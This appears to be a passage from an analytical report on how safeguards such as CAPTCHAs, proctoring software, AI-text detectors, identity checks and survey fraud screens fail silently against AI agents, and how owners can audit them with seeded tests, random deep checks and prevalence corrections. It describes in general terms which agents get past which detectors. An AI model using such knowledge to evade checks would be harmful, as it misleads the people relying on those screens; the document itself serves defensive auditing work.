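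The five-paper limit mainly controls the number of submissions. It also gives prolific authors a reason to choose their best work, much as job applicants do when they can send only a few paid signals of interest. It has no effect on someone who submits a single paper they do not understand.

The video is closer to a signal in Spence's sense, because explaining a proof should take much less work for an author who understands it than for one who does not. But AI can help authors prepare, and reviewers cannot ask them questions during a recording. The video could also count against a capable researcher who explains things badly. The committee describes all these rules as experiments and will not announce decisions on papers until February 2027.

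The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list had 1,665 in early November, before the videos were due. Some of those papers may since have been withdrawn for lack of a video, but a missing video would not show whether the authors misunderstood their paper or ran out of time.

If a limit works, the number of submissions returns to a manageable level, but each paper is no better a guide to its authors' understanding than before. Organisers who look only at the count could mistake this for a solution. To find out whether their screen still works, they would need to test authors' understanding separately, for example by questioning a random sample about their papers.

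## Which failures stay hidden, and why

*Clarkesworld*'s editors could hardly miss the flood of AI-written stories, whereas examiners at Reading marked 63 AI-written exam answers and questioned only four. A failure stays silent when three conditions hold together:

- a wrongly accepted case looks like a good one
- no later event reveals the truth about it
- the owner watches only what the screen catches

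If any of these conditions is absent, the owner may discover the failure. An editor can recognise a clumsy AI story by reading it. An unpaid loan may expose a false identity months later. An owner who checks some accepted cases against evidence other than the screen's own result may find mistakes.

Capable agents mainly make wrong cases look better. Whether a later event reveals the truth depends on the activity. A bank can watch whether loans are repaid, but a survey has no similar check. Owners can most easily change which cases they examine.

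### When an error would come to light

The table applies these conditions to the main screens. The times are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Screen | What the owner sees after a wrong pass | What would later expose the error | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | A careful respondent | A better survey of the same question | Years, usually never |
| CAPTCHA | A solved puzzle or a good score | Spam, bulk buying or other abuse | Minutes to months; never if the account stays quiet |
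| Remote proctoring | An uneventful recording and a good mark | A supervised exam on the same material | Weeks to months, if there is one |
| Online coursework | Work handed in on time | A supervised exam or a harder course | Weeks to a year |
| Plagiarism check | A low similarity score | A conversation in which the student cannot explain the essay | Usually never |
| AI-text detector | A low AI score | The same conversation, or missing drafts | Usually never |
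| Identity check | A face that matches a document | An unpaid loan, a victim's complaint or a police inquiry | Months or years |
| Video interview | Fluent answers | Poor work, extortion or an investigation | Months or years; never if the work is good |
| Application filtered by effort | A tailored letter | The work of the person hired | Months; never for people the employer turned down |

A bank that lends money is more likely than most safeguard owners to notice a failed identity check, because the failure can cost it money. But it may write off the loan as an ordinary bad debt without tracing the loss to the check. An account that criminals use to launder money may cost the bank nothing until the police ask about it.

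An outside comparison sometimes exposes a problem with a survey. In a 2024 survey by the polling company YouGov for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, 12% of people said they went to church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* explains that the research team rechecked the data when the result attracted attention and found no problem with the method.

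The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects households at random from a list of addresses, found a decline instead. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 5% of adults attended a Christian service every week in 2024, down from 8% in 2018. YouGov later re-examined its own data with newer tools and found enough fraudulent respondents to change the main result by "a few points", when the entire reported rise was four points.

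The Bible Society said in the Church Times that YouGov had systems to exclude people outside the UK, repeat entries and inattentive answers, but that significant parts of them were not working. The Bible Society had asked YouGov about the method but could not see its fraud-detection tools. Neither account attributes the false responses to AI agents. Most surveys have no comparable random sample to check them against, so a similar error elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

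YouGov says it has since reduced the share of its UK panellists who fail its fraud tests to under 1%, but that figure also includes only those the tests catch.

### Why the number of flags misleads

The number of frauds that a screen catches depends on three quantities:

**cases caught = submissions × prevalence × detection rate**

The owner knows how many submissions arrived and, after investigating the flags, how many frauds the screen caught, but not how common fraud is or what share of it the screen detects. Many combinations of those two rates produce the same number of caught frauds. The invented example below has 10,000 identity checks in each period and a false positive rate of 1%.

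| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of fraud | 2% | 8% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Frauds caught | 160 | 160 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 640 |
| Honest customers flagged | 98 | 92 |
| Total flags | 258 | 252 |

The screen misses 16 times as many frauds in the later period, but it catches the same number and raises slightly fewer flags in total. Carefully investigating every flag would not reveal the increase in misses. Investigators would confirm 62% of the flags in the earlier period and 63% in the later one, so the screen would seem marginally more accurate.

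If a screen catches 160 frauds in 10,000 checks, we know only that at least 1.6% of the checks were fraudulent. If the screen caught one fraud in ten, it missed another 1,440.

Prevalence is also likely to rise as the detection rate falls, because a method that gets past a screen attracts more people to it. Something similar happened in Sweden, where laboratories used tests from three manufacturers to detect chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The Abbott and Roche tests targeted a stretch of DNA that a new variant of the bacterium lacked, so they missed people infected with it. Becton Dickinson's test targeted a different stretch and detected the variant.

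*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared the share of tests that were positive in the first half of each year.

| Product | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

People with false negative results on the Abbott and Roche tests went untreated and infected others, but someone who saw only those results could have concluded that chlamydia was becoming less common. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, a paper on a similar failure in Finland in 2019, reports that the Swedish variant may have spread for about five years. It reached 64% of cases in some areas. Investigators discovered it while looking into an unexpected 25% fall in cases in one region.

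The falling figures also understated the problem. If the positive rate had stayed at 7.8%, the Abbott and Roche laboratories would have found about 1,700 more cases in the first half of 2006. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate of about 8,000 missed cases for the whole year. The estimate is probably so much higher because infections were rising while the tests missed them.

*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, a 2018 statement by federal prosecutors, describes how managers at U.S. Bank capped alerts about possible money laundering based on how many their staff could handle. Employees sometimes checked a few transactions that fell outside the caps. They regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities, and in some tests as many as 80%. Managers then stopped the testing.

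When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 more suspicious activity reports. Its compliance staff had known about the problem for years, so the failure was hidden only from the regulator, because the bank had concealed the caps.

### Detected and estimated fraud

Government auditors have tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. In *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) distinguishes a fraud "measure", a count of detected fraud, from an "estimate", which can include undetected fraud.

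| Where | Detected | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment benefits during the pandemic | $5.3 billion | $100–135 billion |
| US federal government, each year from 2018 to 2022 | $4.4–7.3 billion | $233–521 billion |
| UK government in 2022–23, outside COVID-19 schemes | £0.57 billion, mostly excluding tax and benefits | £51–81 billion, including tax and benefits |

The US figures cover fraud alone, while the UK figures also include error. The unemployment figures, from GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, allow the best comparison because both cover the same programme and nearly the same period. States had identified only 4% to 5% of the fraud that GAO estimated. Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports that the Labor Department objected that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". But even if the true total were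 $25 billion, a quarter of GAO's lower figure, the states would have found only about a fifth of it.

Part of the gap in the federal figures is fraud that officials know about, because the lower figure counts only fraud confirmed by a court or similar body and leaves out settlements. The lower figure is also incomplete. For 2021, the Defense Department reported no confirmed fraud, although its own inspector general reported at least $1.1 billion. The White House budget office disputes GAO's higher estimate, which comes from a simulation that is sensitive to its assumptions.

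The UK figures come from the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24* (2026). They differ too much in scope to give a detection rate, and the estimate assumes losses of 0.5% to 5% wherever nobody has measured them well. The detected total also depends on how departments count. The Ministry of Defence's figure for 2022–23 fell from £204.5 million to £1.3 million when it counted substantiated cases instead of allegations.

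Detected fraud can rise because there is more fraud, so an organisation needs a separate estimate of how much fraud there is to know whether its controls have improved. Officials often treat a rise in detected fraud as good news. *Combating Fraud*, Bagdoyan's (2026) testimony on behalf of GAO, cites the principle that "Finding fraud is a good thing", since an organisation cannot fight fraud it does not find. This principle is sensible and discourages managers from hiding bad results.

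Few public bodies seem to measure fraud. The Public Sector Fraud Authority reviewed 15 of them in 2023–24 and found that only 20% actively did so. Benefits are an exception. The UK National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives estimates of £6.8 billion overpaid through fraud and £2.0 billion through claimants' mistakes.

### Warning signs that need no detector

An owner can look for signs of failure in ordinary records without judging whether any particular case involved AI, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

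| Warning sign | How a failing screen could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch at the top | AI does the work well | The test was easy or the teaching improved |
| Rejections fall without a change in the rules | Agents replace people or bots that used to fail | The owner is attracting better applicants |
| Screen scores predict later performance less well | The scores reflect an AI's ability | The later task requires different skills |
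| Submissions become more alike | The same AI model wrote many of them | People had the same teacher or used the same template |
| Submissions rise sharply | AI has made them cheap | The field has grown or publicity has attracted people |
| Results differ from those of a similar organisation with another screen | One of the screens is missing cases | The organisations serve different people |

Several signs of cheating together are more informative than one. In Serrano's class at Brown, 54 of the 59 students who finished the course scored above 90 on the take-home midterm, and 23 of them scored exactly 100. Many papers also shared an argument. Enrolment had risen from about 30 to 86 after he announced the take-home format, although honest students may prefer take-home exams too.

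The correlation between homework and exam scores is useful because it does not depend on whether the average looks suspicious. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) compares how students rank on homework with how they rank on exams, and calls a weakening of this correlation "correlation collapse". But if nearly everyone in a class scores 100 on homework, the correlation will be weak whatever the cause, because the homework hardly ranks anyone.

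This sign is harder to read in small classes. Topaz and Bahl calculate that in a class of 59 with scores like those at Brown, a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.26 could be due to chance. When they simulated classes with a true correlation of 0.2 before applying the limits of the marking scale, their test detected it only 23% of the time, compared with 93% for a true correlation of 0.5. A nearly complete loss of correlation between two exams can therefore be detected in one class, but a gradual weakening would only become clear over many classes.

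*Argus* (2026) compares exam results with a score for suspected AI use in homework. In spring 2020, before modern chatbots, students with higher suspicion scores did slightly better on exams (a correlation of 0.16). In spring 2026, students with higher scores did much worse, with correlations of about −0.52 on both midterms and −0.31 on the final. Weaker students may use AI more, so this does not show that AI made anyone learn less. But the change since 2020 makes it less likely that the software is just misclassifying weak students' homework as AI-written.

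*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more reassuring evidence from 138,386 students at the University of Michigan. After ChatGPT's release, grades did not clearly rise more in courses that relied on unsupervised work than in others. The researchers could rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on a 4-point scale. The link between pre-college test scores and grades had not detectably weakened in those courses either.

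One reason may be that instructors were moving back towards supervised assessment. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also cite studies in Israel and Texas that did find higher grades, though the Israeli rise was about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. The Michigan data end in autumn 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents students can use now. A university-wide average could also look normal even if a few courses had the same problem as Serrano's.

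### Screens that were already weak

Some screening tools missed most human cheats before AI agents existed, so their failure against agents may change less than it seems. Proctorio's software caught none of the six students who cheated in the Twente experiment, and bots have long gotten past CAPTCHAs because their operators paid people to solve them. Topaz and Bahl cite a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it.

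Suppose a screen catches 10 of every 100 human cheaters but no agents. If agents replace all the human cheaters, the number that get through rises only from 90 to 100. If the screen had caught 90 of the humans, the number would rise from 10 to 100. The argument therefore works well for webcam proctoring, if Twente's results are typical, but not for a screen that used to catch most of its targets.

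It also assumes that the number of cheaters stays the same. In a group of 10,000 students, if 2% cheat and the screen catches a tenth of them, 180 get through. If cheap agents raise cheating to 6% and the screen catches none, 600 get through. Of the 420 additional cheaters who get through, 20 are due to the loss of detection and 400 to the increase in cheating.

A screen that catches few cheats may still provide useful information about everyone else. Topaz and Bahl report that the researchers who found the pre-AI correlation of 0.59 between supervised and unsupervised scores concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. A critic replied that unsupervised scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher than supervised ones.

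Both could be partly right, since cheating can raise many scores and still leave most stronger students ahead of weaker ones. At Brown the correlation was only 0.06. If AI use explains this, the take-home exam lost most of its ability to rank students, a much greater loss than its poor record of catching cheats would suggest.

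## How to audit a safeguard for silent failure

To find out what a screen misses, its owner needs cases whose origin is known from other evidence. In a seeded test, an auditor with permission submits items of known origin and counts how many the screen catches. A deep check examines a random sample of real submissions far more thoroughly than usual to try to determine their origin. The seeded test gives a detection rate only for the agents the auditor chose to submit. Estimating how many agents are getting through requires evidence about real submissions, which a deep check can provide.

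### Write down what a pass is supposed to mean

An auditor first writes one sentence explaining why passing the safeguard counts as evidence. For a plagiarism check, it might read, "We treat a low similarity score as a sign of honest work because people who cheat usually copy." Writing down the assumed human limit makes it easy to question and helps the auditor choose what to submit as a test, in this case new essays written by an AI model instead of more copied ones.

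The owner should also decide before the audit what counts as a miss. A survey company that lets respondents translate questions with AI wants its check to pass them, while a company measuring general knowledge may want to flag them. It also helps to decide beforehand what result would lead to action, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

Finally, the audit should record what happens after the screen flags something. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check decided whether each test conversation was acceptable, and it failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch. People who read the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI model that scored them recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the check did not use its scores, so a better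 detector would not have helped. An auditor can find this kind of fault by following a few known flags through to the decision.

### Permission, consent and removal

A seeded test deceives the staff who run the screen and may use false information, so someone with the authority to allow it must approve it first. A university can authorise a test of its own marking but not of another university's, and its contract with a supplier may not let it test the supplier's system. Submitting a false identity to a bank can be a crime even if the tester means well, so the bank's lawyers should agree written limits before the test starts, including who may submit items, how many and until when.

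Reviewers can't consent to particular seeded items without learning which ones they are. Their employer can instead tell them that tests will take place during the year and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. People who act as human controls, or whose private records are used in a deep check, can give ordinary informed consent.

Someone outside the review team should also keep a list of the seeded items and remove them from the real records before anyone uses those records to calculate results, publish fraud figures or train a detector. Otherwise, a fictional student's marks can shift a class average, and a fake survey response adds to the contamination the audit was meant to measure. The same person must be able to stop a test before it does harm, for example before a bank lends money to an invented customer or reports one to the police.

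### Why a seeded test needs known people

A seeded test measures both how many agents a screen catches and how many people it wrongly flags. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports on Prolific's comparison of its own check for agents with six other methods. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged 29% of the people. A test that used only agents would have given the illusions a perfect score and missed the genuine respondents they would reject from a survey.

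The controls must really be human, and they should resemble the people the screen normally tests. Prolific chose the members of its panel with the highest approval ratings, which members earn when researchers accept their work. Those ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the submissions for which workers had used ChatGPT, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested 211 people in person, so the researchers knew who was answering, but people may behave differently in a supervised room than at home.

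A test can still work with a few false controls. Wang and colleagues' survey detector compares each respondent with five known humans. Replacing one of the five with an AI response lowered the detector's average AUROC only from 0.751 to 0.730, and replacing two lowered it to 0.692. False controls also distort the false positive rate, because the auditor counts a correct flag on a hidden AI user as a mistake.

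Reviewers should not know which items the auditor planted. A marker who expects AI-written essays that week will look harder than usual, so the test will measure that extra effort. The markers at Reading were not warned, and the AI answers were too small a share of the pile to reveal the test.

If the audit also asks people to judge cases independently, they should not see the screen's result first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that showing people an AI model's decisions on the form they used to check them biased their answers towards the model's. Staff at Twente had a similar problem when they clicked through the moments Proctorio had highlighted.

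### The fictitious applicants for health coverage

A US government audit shows what a seeded test can find in a working system. Americans who buy health insurance through the federal marketplace can receive a subsidy, which the government pays directly to the insurer. The marketplace is supposed to verify each applicant's identity, citizenship and income. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes how investigators tested these checks by applying in the names of 20 invented people, some online and others through insurance brokers. The investigators behaved like ordinary customers, and when the marketplace asked for documents, they sent fictitious ones or none.

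| | Late 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious applicants | 4 | 20, including the first 4 |
| Initially approved | 4 | 19 |
| Still covered in September 2025 | – | 18 |
| Subsidies paid to insurers each month | About $2,350 | Over $10,000 |

The marketplace approved 19 of the investigators' 20 applications, and the investigators abandoned the other because a broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one applicant's coverage for lack of citizenship documents. It told another applicant that it had confirmed their income from the documents they sent, although the investigators had sent none. An auditor reading the marketplace's records would have found a completed income check.

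GAO had clear authority for the test. The chairs of three congressional committees had asked for the review, and GAO worked under published standards for government audits and investigations. The test still cost money, since insurers received subsidies for people who did not exist. An organisation that copies the design should decide beforehand who will cancel the accounts and recover the payments.

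GAO warns that the results of its seeded test do not generalise to all enrolments. The test showed that false applications can succeed, but not how many do in practice, so GAO also searched the marketplace's records for signs of actual misuse. More than 29,000 Social Security numbers each had over 365 days of subsidised coverage in 2023. One number had more than 71 years of coverage across more than 125 policies. Some of these cases may be typing errors, but the search and the seeded test together make a stronger case than either alone.

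GAO had run similar tests for 2014 to 2016 with similar results, so the weaknesses had lasted about a decade. The agency that runs the marketplace had meanwhile added controls, including a three-way call between the customer, the broker and the marketplace's call centre for applications without a valid Social Security number. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) reports that this control did not stop two of the fictitious applicants. It recommends that the agency periodically review whether its new controls work, and the health department agreed.

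After the agency tightened its login rules in March 2024, it saw a large fall in login sessions per broker and took this as a sign that fewer brokers were sharing passwords. It may well have been right. But its own figures also show that confirmed complaints about enrolments and plan changes that customers had not authorised more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so success against shared passwords was weak evidence about the wider problem of unauthorised changes.

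GAO submitted no genuine applications as controls, so its test could not measure how often the checks turn away people who are entitled to coverage. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans*, reports that the Trump administration removed about 760,000 people from marketplace plans in an anti-fraud drive and has since restored some of them, but has given few details of the process. Without a published count of mistaken removals, outsiders can't tell whether the drive mostly removed false enrolments or also cut off many eligible people.

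### What a test with no errors can show

A screen that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use. If it wrongly flags a share q of people, the chance that it flags none of n people is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The result is known as the rule of three:

**no errors in n independent trials → 95% upper limit of about 3/n**

A test on 30 people that produces no false positives is therefore still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 10%. With 300 people the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. If the test produces one false positive, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of people tested.

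Prolific's check flagged none of 124 human controls, so its false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%. On every platform except MTurk, it flagged 1% of respondents or fewer. False positives alone could account for those flags, so there may have been no agents among those respondents. On MTurk, the highest figure was about 16% of 400 responses, or about 64, whereas a 2.4% false positive rate would produce only about 10. Most of the flagged MTurk respondents were therefore probably automated, unless MTurk's human workers trigger the check far more often than the controls did.

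The same arithmetic is less reassuring about missed agents. The check caught all 125 agent surveys, but these came from only five agents, and the twenty-fifth run of one agent reveals little about a different one. Even if the five had been a random sample of all agents in use, catching every one of them would leave open the possibility that the check misses up to 45% of agent types. (The rule of three is too rough for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

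Detection rates can vary widely between agents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 caught two of them in every run, three in none, and the other four in 8% to 60% of runs. An auditor who tested only the first two would have reported a detection rate of 100%, while the average across all nine was about 34%. No single check in the study caught every agent reliably. The owner of a safeguard should therefore include as many kinds of agent as they can manage in a seeded test, and report the detection rate for each one separately.

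### Working back from flags to prevalence

An owner who has measured a detector's error rates can use them to estimate prevalence from the flag rate. Flags come from agents that the detector catches and from people it flags by mistake:

**flag rate = detection rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)**

Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, which is the share of people the detector correctly passes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves the equation for prevalence, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical tests:

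**prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)**

Wang and colleagues' survey detector catches 27.7% of agents at a false positive rate of 5%. If it flags 6% of respondents, the estimated prevalence of agents is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.277 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.227, which is 4.4%. If it flags 5%, the estimate is zero, because it would flag 5% of respondents in a survey with no agents. If it flags 4%, the estimate is an impossible −4.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction and sets negative estimates to zero.

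The 4.4% estimate is very uncertain. In a survey of 1,000 people, chance alone could move the flag rate between about 4.5% and 7.5%, which would move the estimate between zero and about 11%. Wrong assumptions about the detector's error rates would also change the estimate. The table keeps the flag rate at 6% and changes one error rate at a time.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
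|---|---|---|
| 27.7% (average) | 5% | 4.4% |
| 26.7% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 27.7% | 4% | 8.4% |
| 44.6% (survey where the detector did best) | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10.5% (survey where it did worst) | 5% | 18% |

A one-point error in the detection rate barely changes the estimate, but a one-point error in the false positive rate nearly doubles it. When agents are rare, most submissions come from people, so a small increase in how often the detector flags people adds many false flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in estimates of harmful online content. It also warns that error rates from a convenient test set may not hold for real material, which would make the correction wrong too. Because the estimate is so sensitive to the false positive rate, an audit with a limited budget has good reason to recruit more human controls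 before adding more runs of the same agent.

The formula also needs a detector that flags agents much more often than people, because it divides by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In Gordon's tests, mouse tracking caught 94% of agents and flagged 4% of people, a difference of 90 points. Reverse shibboleths caught 47% and flagged 31%, a difference of 16. A one-point error in the flag rate would change the estimated prevalence by about one point with mouse tracking and about six points with reverse shibboleths. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability. If a detector flags agents and people equally often, the denominator is zero and the flag rate provides no information about prevalence.

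Tiny test sets can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three examples for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected figures fell below zero. The correction is also useless when the detector never flags anything. The coffee chatbot's check flagged none of 100 conversations, and *Catching One in Five* points out that no correction can recover the true number of defects from a flag rate of zero.

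An estimate therefore needs a range that reflects every source of uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly and that several alternatives treat the detector's error rates as exactly known. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recalculated its estimate 10,000 times, randomly varying both the sample and the detector's error rates each time, and reported the middle 95% of the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides another interval and a way to divide a limited number of test items between the two groups to make it as narrow as possible.

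Uncertainty in the false positive rate can greatly change the estimated share of agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports a 2.4% false positive rate, or about 5 of 211 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5.4%. The study's tests flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific. If the tests catch every agent, the measured false positive rate implies that 3.7% of those respondents were agents, while the upper limit implies under 1%. On MTurk, where the tests flagged 41%, the estimate is well over a third at either rate. These estimates could be too high because they don't account for people at home who trigger the tests by pasting text.

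### Comparing two detectors

An owner who does not know either detector's error rates can still learn something from how far the two agree. Suppose one detector correctly identifies 60 agents in a batch and another correctly identifies 50, with 30 in common. The first detector caught 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the agents, its 60 must be 60% of the total, so there were 100:

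**estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100**

The two detectors found 80 different agents between them, and the estimate implies that both missed another 20. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

This only works if being caught by one detector makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be caught by the other. An agent that evades one detector often evades another that checks for the same thing. If the batch also contained 100 agents that neither detector could recognise, the overlap would not change and the estimate would still be 100, half the true total. For example, two AI-text detectors trained on text from older models could both miss text from a new one.

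The estimate can also be too high if the detectors tend to catch different agents. Rilla and colleagues' agents fell into groups that tended to fail different checks. Suppose that 100 agents are split equally between two types, and that one detector catches 90% of the first type and 10% of the second, while the other does the reverse. Each detector would catch 50 agents, but only about 9 agents would be caught by both, so the estimate would be nearly 280.

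False positives cause a similar error. If 10 of the first detector's 60 flags and 10 of the second's 50 were people, and no person was flagged by both, the correct estimate would be 50 × 40 / 30, or about 67 agents. The owner should therefore investigate the flags before using them.

Both detectors must also be able to examine the same items, because their overlap shows little about items that only one of them can judge. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compared manual review with an AI-text detector on four surveys and found only partial agreement. In one survey, reviewers judged 62 of 81 responses to be legitimate, but 47 of those were the wrong length for the detector.

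Comparing two detectors is most useful as a warning. If a detector based on typing and another based on account history have always agreed on most cases and then start to disagree, at least one has probably changed. Continued agreement is weaker evidence that both still work, because both may be missing the same new agents.

### Investigating a random sample

Deep checks avoid most of these assumptions but take much more work per case. The auditor draws a random sample of accepted cases and investigates each with evidence the screen did not use. A university might ask students to discuss their essays, and a bank might ask customers to visit a branch. Each accepted case must have a known chance of selection, because staff who pick the cases that look odd will mostly find the kind of fraud they already recognise.

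In the invented example of 10,000 identity checks, missed frauds rose from 40 to 640 while the number of flags hardly changed. If the bank had thoroughly investigated 300 randomly chosen accepted customers in each period, it would have expected to find about 1 fraud in the first sample and about 20 in the second, a difference too large for chance to plausibly hide.

The rule of three applies here too. If 300 deep checks find no agents, agents probably make up less than 1% of accepted cases, assuming a deep check never misses one. If 200 checks find 10, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 9%. Half-hour conversations with 300 students would take 150 hours of staff time, so a university might do this once a year instead of every week.

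| Method | What the owner needs | Most likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | A flag rate, and error rates from a seeded test | Real agents or people differ from those in the test |
| Two detectors | Confirmed flags from both | Both detectors miss the same agents |
| Random deep checks | Independent evidence about each sampled case | People refuse to take part, or the evidence is itself mistaken |

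Sehgal and colleagues did something close to a deep check of AI-assisted people on Prolific. They had ChatGPT histories that workers had donated for earlier research, and they asked the same workers for their Prolific records. The records covered 712,930 submissions by 408 workers between December 2022 and February 2026. They then looked for ChatGPT conversations that took place while a worker was completing a study. Participants gave informed consent, and a university ethics board approved the research.

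ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of the submissions, with a 95% interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. The interval is wide for so many submissions because 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. Treating every submission as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 0.97% to 1.02%. When the same people pass a screen repeatedly, an audit should base its uncertainty on the number of people rather than the number of passes.

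The approval figures show a silent failure. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, so the approval rate could not have revealed the AI use. They also approved all 60 submissions for which the workers' chats contained a study's explicit ban on AI. More than half of the assisted submissions used AI for ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's check for AI-assisted answers does not cover. A seeded test with AI text only in open-ended answers would have missed this gap.

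Direct evidence also revealed more AI use than surveys did. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which kept their individual answers hidden, and this method gave an estimate of 14%. Among the 408 workers who donated their histories, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study. The donors all used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of survey respondents. But if the weekly users in the survey behaved like the donors, at least 43% of all respondents should have said yes.

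The sample was not random, however. Of the 767 people who had donated chat histories, 425 agreed to share their Prolific records. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate, while leaving out other AI services probably lowered it, so the estimate could be too high or too low. An AI model classified the submissions, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human judges on 100 of them. The study is strong evidence that assistance was rare among these workers, but a platform could get a more representative figure by drawing its own random sample.

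### Repeating the test when models improve

A detection rate describes the agents that existed when someone measured it. *From case counts to probability sampling* notes, in a simulation of disease surveillance, that the Rogan–Gladen correction depends on stable error rates. Each new AI model can change a screen's error rates, so a correction based on an old test can make a current prevalence estimate wrong even if nobody has altered the screen.

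Anthropic has rechecked one of its own hiring tests against successive models. Since early 2024, it has given applicants for some engineering jobs a take-home test in which they make a program run faster on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken it. Anthropic lets applicants use AI, so the test relies on a different human limit, which is that few people can find the best improvements in a few hours.

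Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that the four-hour hiring test worked well at first, and its top early scorer went on to do excellent work. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost all the human applicants. A high score no longer showed much about most candidates, although the test could still identify the very best.

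Hume redesigned the test around the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle and cut the time limit to two hours. The new version lasted several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5, before its release, reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human result within two hours. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on AI, so even the top human score did not measure unaided skill.

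A seeded test can easily give false reassurance. Hume next wrote a different problem, and Opus 4.5 failed to find the most efficient solution until he let it think for longer. An auditor who runs an agent once on its default settings may therefore record a failure when the agent would succeed for a slightly more patient user. Auditors should use the strongest settings an ordinary user could choose and run each agent more than once.

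For the third version, Hume chose programming puzzles unlike anything the model was likely to have seen. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried. He then asked colleagues who were less familiar with the puzzles to attempt them, and they could still outperform the model. This check was essential because a test that both AI and people fail is no use for hiring. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. However, the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original task did.

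Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as capable, but it had also hired dozens of engineers with this test and needed it to work. The account dates from January 2026. Anthropic has since built stronger models, including Mythos 5, so the account is not evidence that the third version still works.

Most owners cannot try a model before its release, but they can retest soon afterwards. A fixed schedule, such as every three months, is easy to plan but may leave a screen ineffective for weeks after a major release. It makes sense to retest both on a schedule and soon after major releases, and also whenever a supplier updates a detector or someone changes its cutoff. Retesting only after famous releases isn't enough, because a model's name gives little indication of whether a detector will fail on it. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors worked on most new models but failed badly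 on two.

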